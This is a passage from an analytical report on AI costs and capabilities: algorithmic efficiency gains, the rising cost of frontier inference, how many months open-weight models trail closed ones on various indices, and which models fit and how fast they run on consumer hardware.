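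On the other hand, some of the 16x to 60x probably isn't progress in training. In the data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level of capability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing, on Epoch AI's estimates. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of computing, not because someone discovered an enormous improvement that week. Later developers have also had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks. And many recent models reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the cost from the developer's training budget to the user's bill.

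The true rate for a follower is probably between the two figures, but that range is wide. A training run that needs $10 million of computing today would need about $1.7 million in a year at 6x, $620,000 at 16x and $170,000 at 60x, not counting any fall in chip prices. A university might be able to afford $170,000, but not $1.7 million.

### Improvements that pay off mainly at large scale

All these rates assume that a better algorithm saves everyone the same proportion of computing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the biggest improvements don't. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of that gain, they trained small language models, removed the improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing the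 model then needed to predict text equally well.

Most of the improvements were minor. Changes to how a network normalises its internal signals, or to the procedure that adjusts its parameters, usually improved efficiency by less than 2x each. Their benefits also overlapped. The individual gains, including the one from switching to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x more efficient. Even with an allowance for untested improvements, the total for small models was below 100x, far below 22,000x.

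The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before the transformer, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The transformer needed 7.9x less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy prediction target and 29x less to reach a harder one, which takes more computing. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77x less at the scale of leading models in 2017. Developers also changed how they divide computing between more parameters and more training text. The older rule worked well enough for the small models on which researchers had derived it, but became more wasteful as models grew.

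At the scale of 2023, their extrapolation accounts for a total gain of 3,360x. The move to the transformer contributes 352x and the better division of the budget 3.7x, so everything else contributes only about 2.6x. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88$$

These are long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Kimi K2 has over 30,000 times as many. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether more recent improvements also favour large budgets. But the gap between the transformer and the LSTM widened within the tested range, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

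For a small actor that trains its own models, this changes the earlier example, in which a new method cut costs tenfold for both a university with $1 million and a company with $100 million. Suppose instead that it cuts costs 8-fold for the university and 29-fold for the company. The university can now do what used to cost $8 million, and the company what used to cost $2.9 billion, so the company's advantage, measured at the old method's costs, has grown from 100-fold to about 360-fold. The budgets of notable models have been growing about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from that growth. If so, a laboratory whose budget stayed the same would have seen much less progress. Small actors who download or rent a finished model don't have this problem, because somebody else has already paid for the large-scale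 training.

### Why the newest capabilities cost so much to run

The best benchmark score gets more expensive to achieve over time, even as the cost of matching any fixed score falls. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-holding model on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, although the price per token was generally falling. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the total cost rises tenfold.

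The number of tokens has grown partly because of reasoning. Users can also have a model try the same problem many times and keep the best result. A model working as an agent runs programs, looks at the results and tries something else, sometimes for hours, generating more tokens at every step.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from users paying more to run the models. When *The Price of Progress* held running cost constant, the scores of the best-value models on the science questions rose only about half as fast. In mathematics and coding, the same adjustment slowed progress by less than a fifth. It made no difference for the seven models that set records on the science questions, but seven data points are hardly enough to separate the effect of rising cost from the effect of time.

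Testing AI models has also become expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars with some models. A small university group that wants to check a developer's claims may be unable to afford these tests and have to rely on companies that run them and keep some of their data private.

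Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives detailed figures for the cost of work at the frontier. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, to choose 68 unsolved ones that he thought difficult and significant. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts at all 68 problems cost roughly $20,000.

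Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts (Astra solved some problems repeatedly) cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and no more than about $5,100 together. Nearly all the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Somebody who knew in advance which problems Astra could solve could have had a proof for a few hundred dollars, but finding that out meant paying for the failures too. A large laboratory can afford those failures much more easily than a mathematics department can.

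(The Lean requirement pushes costs up too. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. That list doesn't include what outside solvers spent.)

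### How long does a new capability stay expensive?

Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that high running costs are a lasting feature of how reasoning models improve. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times as much computing to reason through answers raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning takes 10,000 times more RL.

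RL was still good value at first because it was a tiny part of the training cost. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord read an xAI chart as suggesting that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and he concluded that developers would have to rely mostly on longer reasoning after that. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost each time the model is used.

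Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that new capabilities are often expensive to use at first, but disagrees about how long they stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the cost fell by roughly 3x even though token use fell by more than 8x. That pace is about 5x a year, the low end of the 5x to 10x that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend. Under that trend, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

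One pair of models on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rate, but the range is close to the other estimates that count every token. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow. Models below a certain size probably can't be competent agents, however well their developers train them. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the cheap replacement may be worse at real work than the expensive original.

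Epoch AI has good reason to doubt the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. He found a similar pattern when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. But better RL algorithms can change the slope, and one experiment that Epoch AI cites more than doubled it, although with far less computing than OpenAI used. The best models have also kept improving since Ord wrote. This is evidence against the idea that cheap progress was about to end, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

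Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR, a research organisation, to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord warned that METR had apparently estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

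Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* takes a third position, that a bill can grow either because the model is doing a bigger job or because it is spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. If an agent costs 5% of a person's wage for both a one-hour task and a ten-hour task, the longer task costs ten times as much, but the agent is just as cheap relative to a person. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts use invented data, so the paper offers a helpful distinction rather than a finding. One could test this suspicion by checking whether costs have been growing faster than time horizons.

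For small actors the distinction is only partly reassuring. A firm that would otherwise hire an engineer can compare the agent's bill with a salary, but a charity that could never have afforded the engineer has to consider the absolute size of the bill, which is rising.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because one is describing the price of a capability when it's new and the other what happens to that price afterwards. A buyer with a fixed budget needs to combine the two. Suppose the launch price of the newest capability rises by a factor $g$ each year, and the price of any existing capability falls by a factor $r$. For a buyer who can't afford the newest at launch, capabilities that came out a year apart become affordable

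$$1 + \frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

years apart. With $g = 3$ and $r = 10$, that is about a year and a half. With $g = 18$ and $r = 5$ it is 2.8 years. These rates come from different benchmarks, so the results are only rough, but they imply that such a buyer moves forward at somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the speed of the frontier. The science questions, where progress at constant cost was about half the headline rate, fit into that range. So falling prices keep bringing new capabilities within reach, and the wait for each one gets longer as long as launch prices keep rising.

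A shortage of computing power could lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a shortage as likely if current trends continue, and expects it to raise the price of frontier access while everyday users move to smaller models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. If memory is scarce, anyone who wants a frontier agent has to outbid people who could use the same chips to run dozens of cheaper agents.

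## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

A buyer who can't afford a frontier agent can use an open-weight model instead, so it matters how far behind those models are. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that they were about a year behind. Its later averages, mentioned above, are three and four months, and other measurements range from two to ten months. The estimates differ partly because people count the months differently and partly because they use different tests.

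### Months and points

The lag on a given day is the number of months since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the best open-weight model available that day. The gap is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on that day.

A new closed record immediately widens the capability gap but does not change the time lag. The lag grows by a day each day and falls only when an open-weight model beats at least one more of the earlier closed records.

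Both things happened in 2026, according to a table of ECI scores that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September. (Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, so scores from different editions shouldn't be mixed. Kimi K2.6, for example, has 151.0 in this edition but had 151.6 in May.) In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and the gap widened from 7.6 points to 10.7. The lag stayed at five months, because the first closed model to score above 151.0 was still Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November.

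In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 widened the gap to 11.5 points. A week later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored one point higher than Kimi K2.6 and narrowed the gap by the same amount. But it still scored just below Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag, by then almost seven months, didn't fall. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, passing three earlier closed-model records. That halved the gap and cut the lag from nearly eight months to 4.4.

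The gap in points also depends on how fast closed models improve, so it can widen even as the lag in months shrinks. DeepSeek-V2 came close to GPT-4's score in May 2024, almost 14 months after GPT-4's release, but it was only three points behind the best closed model of its day because closed models had hardly improved in the meantime. Two years later, Kimi K2.6 lagged by only five months but was more than seven points behind.

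Because every score in the September table comes from one edition, it allows a like-for-like series. These are some of the open-weight models that set a record for their kind:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag at release (months) | Gap that day (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 | 9.6 |
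| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

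Most of the scores have margins of error of two or three points, so no single row is precise. Still, the lag was about a month in both July 2024 and January 2025, and it was longer than four months for every model from November 2025 on. A lag taken on release day is also a best case, since it then grows until the next open-weight record. (For Kimi K3 it's slightly better than the best case. Moonshot first offered the model only as a service and planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).)

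### Why four months and eight points don't seem to match

At the frontier's pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 8 points should correspond to

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

and not to the four months that Epoch AI reported alongside it. An obvious suspicion is that Epoch AI measured the lag on the days when open-weight models came out, when it is shortest, and averaged the gap over the whole period. It didn't. Epoch AI calculated both figures for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged each over the same days.

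Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI uses bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculating every model's score from each sample. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it can be a couple of points behind and still count as having caught up. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

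The remaining month is easy to explain. The frontier moved faster than its long-run average over the stretch that matters here. In the September table it rose from 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro the following April, which is about 21 points a year, and at that speed 8 points take only four and a half months. (October was a low starting point, as GPT-5 Pro had barely improved on GPT-5.)

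The 5% rule is a reasonable way to identify which closed models an open-weight model *might* be as good as. But the fewer tests a model has been scored on, the less certain its score is, and the more easily it can outscore a better model in 5% of the samples. The rule therefore gives a shorter lag when there is less evidence. For someone who wants to know how far a downloaded model is behind the best closed models, six months is the better figure.

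Epoch AI's earlier average was similarly generous, counting DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 although it scored a point lower. But that study averaged the lag over levels of capability instead of over days, so each stretch of the scale counted equally however long the frontier had stayed there. The average lag was more exactly 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the interval on the study's 7-point gap ran from 0 to 14. The gap closed completely for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The wide intervals and the change of method are further reasons not to take the increase from three months to four as a sign that open models have fallen further behind.

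(Comparisons on single benchmarks from the same years look worse. At the start of 2025 Epoch AI found that o1 led Phi-4, the best downloadable model when o1 came out, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 closed most of the distance to o1 on the ECI within weeks.)

### Tests that developers haven't seen

Public benchmark questions are on the internet, so developers can train their models on them. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret and runs the models itself. If open-weight developers train on public questions more than closed developers do, their models should trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones.

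Seventeen benchmarks, nine public and eight private, have results for enough models to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Based on about 110 such crossings, the lag by mid-2026 is 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones, so public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

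The size of that difference is uncertain. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private, so the private group may look harder for open-weight models partly because of its subject matter. Several of the private tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and the puzzles in ARC-AGI have passed through the servers of the companies whose models took the test. Both leaks favour closed models and would make the lag look too long. Not every model took every test, so deciding which crossings to count required judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and people overruled some of them.

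Results on individual unfamiliar tests mostly agree with the longer figure. In WeirdML, models write code for strange machine-learning problems that reward careful thought about the data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracks 19 such tasks up to the summer of 2025. Open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, but neither it nor any other open-weight model had caught up with the first closed reasoning models after eleven months. The paper rightly calls its conclusions tentative, because it had so little data to extrapolate from. The ECI puts DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview in the opposite order, with DeepSeek-R1 ahead on the day it came out, which shows how much the choice of test matters.

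In September 2026 Epoch AI reported results from a test of reasoning about furniture assembly that uses 60 photos from three IKEA builds. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose steadily, that lag meant a gap of about 36 percentage points, which would matter much more than the lag itself to someone choosing a model for this task.

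### What the US government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek itself had reported results similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

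CAISI's method resembles the ECI's. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about $10^{460/400} \approx 14$ times as high.

CAISI's average gives equal weight to mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, but the gap varies widely between subjects. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, about level with Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of mostly secret abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. A user who mainly wants help with mathematics would find the lag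 much shorter than eight months, while one who mainly ports software might find it longer.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

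The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* is sceptical of the DeepSeek result. It suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and it points to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, on which the distance between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant. That is a fair warning about a government that wants its own industry to lead. In CAISI's favour, it chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Nobody outside can check PortBench, but the ECI provides an independent comparison for both models:

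| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | About 2 months | Up to 2 months (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| ECI, September 2026, taking scores at face value | 8.5 months | 6.9 months |
| CAISI | About 8 months | About 6 months |

The Artificial Analysis row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which compares the release date of each record-setting open-weight model with that of the first closed model to get the same score. The ECI row uses the same method. So a strict reading of the ECI supports CAISI, and the contrast between "four months" and "eight months" is smaller than it looks. Part of it comes from the 5% rule, and part comes from CAISI testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wasn't the best open-weight model on the ECI that April. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier,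 scored almost two points higher and was only five months behind.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a small change in a model's score can change its measured lag by months. It scored 149.2 on the ECI. A little over one more point, which is less than its margin of error, would have taken it past both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and cut its lag from 8.5 months to about five.

These sources also differ on whether the lag is growing. In yaroslavvb's series, it peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then shrinks to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, it was shortest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark. The ECI series above looks more like this comparison. Because the lag peaks in one series only a month before it reaches its low in another, almost any claim about the trend depends on the starting date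 and the index used.

### Practice, leaks or bad hosting?

The most damaging explanation for open-weight models doing worse on private tests is contamination, meaning that the models memorised benchmark answers from their training data. A milder one is that developers tuned their models to the kind of problem in well-known benchmarks, for example by training on thousands of similar exercises. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The difference matters to users because tuning gives a model a real but narrow skill, which still helps with work that resembles the benchmark, whereas memorised answers don't. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

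A third possibility is that many public tests have become too easy for a gap to show, as in mathematics, where every good model scores above 95%. Converting scores to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) partly corrects for this. For GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, CAISI's results give:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's advantage in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0x |
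| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4x |
| PortBench (software) | Non-public | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0x |

The 4-point gap in science is a twofold difference in the odds of a correct answer, so the models look close there partly because their scores are near the maximum. That can't explain why the gap is much larger on the unpublished software test than on the published one. The two tests measure different kinds of programming, so some of the difference could reflect real skill. But tuning to the published test, or its leakage into training data, is a more natural explanation, especially since DeepSeek V4 Pro shows almost the same pattern.

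Poor hosting, by contrast, would exaggerate the gap. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often use other companies that host the same weights. These hosts can introduce subtle errors that make the model score below its true ability. Such errors could account for some of the 8-to-10-month gap on private benchmarks. They can't account for much of the gap CAISI found, because CAISI ran both models on servers it rented itself and checked the set-up by reproducing scores the developers had published.

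Even a correctly installed model can perform worse than it should. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short instruction, recommended by Z.ai, about how to format the answer. A researcher who wants to know how good the weights are should correct for problems like these. But a small firm that buys from a mediocre host, or doesn't know about the recommended instruction, still gets the lower performance, so its actual lag may be longer than the measured one.

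The evidence suggests that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about six to eight months on unfamiliar work in the first half of 2026, compared with the four months that Epoch AI's main figure suggests. The upper end of the private-benchmark range, ten months, is less convincing because bad hosting and leaks to closed developers both inflate it. These estimates cover only released models, so they understate the lead of a developer that holds back its best model.

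### Where things stood in late 2026

Kimi K3 was the best result for open-weight models in some time. In Epoch AI's September table, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released higher-scoring models by the day it came out. By mid-August DeepSeek had released an updated V4 Pro, which scored 155.2, a little over seven points behind Claude Fable 5 and about six months behind in time. The table ends there and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

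In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June the corresponding scores were 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2. The 18-point gap in November is not comparable with the 9-point gap in June, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. The new version gives weight to tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. We also cannot convert the 18 points into months without knowing how last spring's closed models score on the new version.

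Tom's Hardware also estimates that the lag could reach nine months if chip controls and new defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back, compared with the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September. The article cites a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This appears to be Barry's result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity.

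The order of the developers is a little more informative than the points. In July, two companies had released models that scored above the best open-weight model. By late November, at least four companies had models above Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic in the lead, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta in some order. The two rankings come from different indices, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with open-weight models having lost some of the ground that Kimi K3 gained.

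## What can a person or small organisation run on its own hardware?

The leading open-weight models are free to download, but few people own a computer that can hold one. Whether a model will run on a machine depends mainly on how much memory the machine has, and how quickly the model generates text depends on how fast the machine can read that memory. A buyer can estimate both from a few published numbers.

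### Will the model fit?

A byte is eight bits, so a model's weights take up

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 16 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on one top-end gaming card, Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, is far too large for that card. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), so its weights alone need about 525 GB at 4 bits.

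Real files are larger than the formula's estimate, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The formula gives 408 GB for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, but the 4-bit version occupies about 493 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). At the same ratio, Mistral Large 4 would need over 630 GB. Its mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this, because every expert still has to be in memory.

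The machine also needs memory for the cache, the intermediate results it keeps for the text processed so far, which grows with every token. In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated what fits on a gaming card by allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GiB of cache for a context of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for the software. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) On those assumptions, an RTX 5090 holds a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, and the older 24 GB RTX 4090 holds one of up to about 27 billion.

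Long answers lower these limits a lot. Epoch AI noted that some reasoning models already averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 GiB of cache. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because there are ways to shrink the cache. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B fits comfortably in 32 GB, though with limited context, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*.

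### How fast will it write?

To write one token, the machine has to read every active parameter from memory. If it is serving one user, this sets a ceiling on its speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active parameters}}$$

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, can read 273 GB per second from memory. Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 14.6 GB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and because it is a dense model, the machine reads all 14.6 GB for each token. This limits its speed to $273/14.6 \approx 19$ tokens per second. Apple gives a bandwidth of 614 GB per second for its M5 Max chip and 1.2 TB per second for the M5 Ultra, which raises the limit to about 42 and 82 tokens per second, respectively.

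Nineteen tokens per second is faster than most people read. But a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it finishes would take 18 minutes at that speed and about four minutes on the M5 Ultra.

Mixture-of-experts models generate text much faster. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so the DGX Spark can generate at most about 170 tokens per second with it, or 20,000 tokens in two minutes. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion, which at the M5 Ultra's bandwidth allows about 43 tokens per second. A dense model of the same total size would run at two tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit desktops with a lot of fairly slow memory, while dense models suit gaming cards, which have less memory but usually faster memory.

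Actual speeds are normally below the ceiling because the machine also has to read the cache. Drafting tokens with a small model, as data centres do, can raise speed above the ceiling by producing more than one token each time the machine reads the weights. The ceiling applies only to writing. A machine can process many tokens of the user's text at once, so its speed on a long document depends more on how fast it does arithmetic than on how fast it reads memory.

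### What fewer bits cost

Quantisation, which means storing parameters with fewer bits, saves memory and speeds up text generation, because there is less data to read from memory. It also introduces rounding errors. Suppose a group of parameters ranges from −0.7 to 0.7. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so a simple scheme can round each parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.1, storing 0.234 as 0.2. The maximum error is 0.05, compared with about 0.003 for 8 bits and 0.12 for 3 bits.

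Removing one bit from each parameter roughly doubles the rounding error but always saves the same amount of memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 8 saves 32 GB with very little rounding error, and going from 8 to 4 saves another 16 GB. Going from 4 to 3 saves only 4 GB and still roughly doubles the error, which helps explain why so many people stop at 4.

The effect of rounding on the quality of answers is harder to estimate. Epoch AI warns that quantising below 4 bits tends to reduce quality significantly, but it gives no figure, and the loss at 4 bits is likely to differ between models and tasks. A small firm can test a hosted full-precision version of a model against a local 4-bit one on its own past work. A hundred jobs would be enough to reveal a large loss, but not one of two or three percentage points.

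### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI used its fitting rule to estimate how far models that run on one gaming card trail the frontier. It limited models to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best card and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out, then found the best open-weight models within the limit. For each of four measures, it fitted one line to these models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

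| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers users prefer | 12.4 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below what OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. But Grok 4, a frontier model released six days before EXAONE, scored 87%.

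The first three rows agree partly because the Artificial Analysis index at the time included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The table therefore contains closer to two independent measurements than four, with lags of about seven and twelve months. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since developers can't tune a model in advance to questions that users make up on the spot. But users also reward a pleasant style, and small models might be worse at that for reasons unrelated to benchmarks, so the result doesn't prove that the warning is right.

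The lags may also be a little short because the fitting rule assumes 4-bit weights, while the scores came from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's own tests and the developers, who probably ran most of the models at higher precision. If so, the study combined the size of the quantised model with the scores of the original. However, Epoch AI only counted models that fit entirely on the card. An owner who accepts slow answers can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, and Epoch AI thought that allowing this would reduce the gap modestly.

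On LM Arena, models small enough to run on a gaming card were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. In August 2025 the best of these small models scored 1,382 and GPT-5 scored 1,461. If both trends continued, a model on a gaming card would overtake the best model in the world in less than two years. This is hard to believe, because a developer with a data centre can apply the same methods to a bigger model. Some of the small models' progress also came from moving to a larger card, which can happen again only when Nvidia releases one.

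As of 26 November 2026, Epoch AI listed no newer edition of the study, so its figures describe models more than a year old. Epoch AI later estimated an average lag of four months for open-weight models of any size, but that estimate uses a different index and can't show whether the lag for models that fit on a graphics card has since shrunk or grown.

None of the four measures is a good guide to agent work that goes on for hours. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, they look almost the same on a set of short questions. Over a job of 50 steps in which any mistake is fatal, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 22%:

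$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad 0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller, but a weaker model is probably also worse at noticing them. Agents also accumulate long contexts, and on a gaming card the cache has to share memory with the weights. So it would be surprising if the lag on long tasks were as short as seven months. Mistakes build up much less when a programmer checks each change as the model makes it, and a model with 27 billion parameters may well be good enough for that kind of work.

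### What the hardware costs in late 2026

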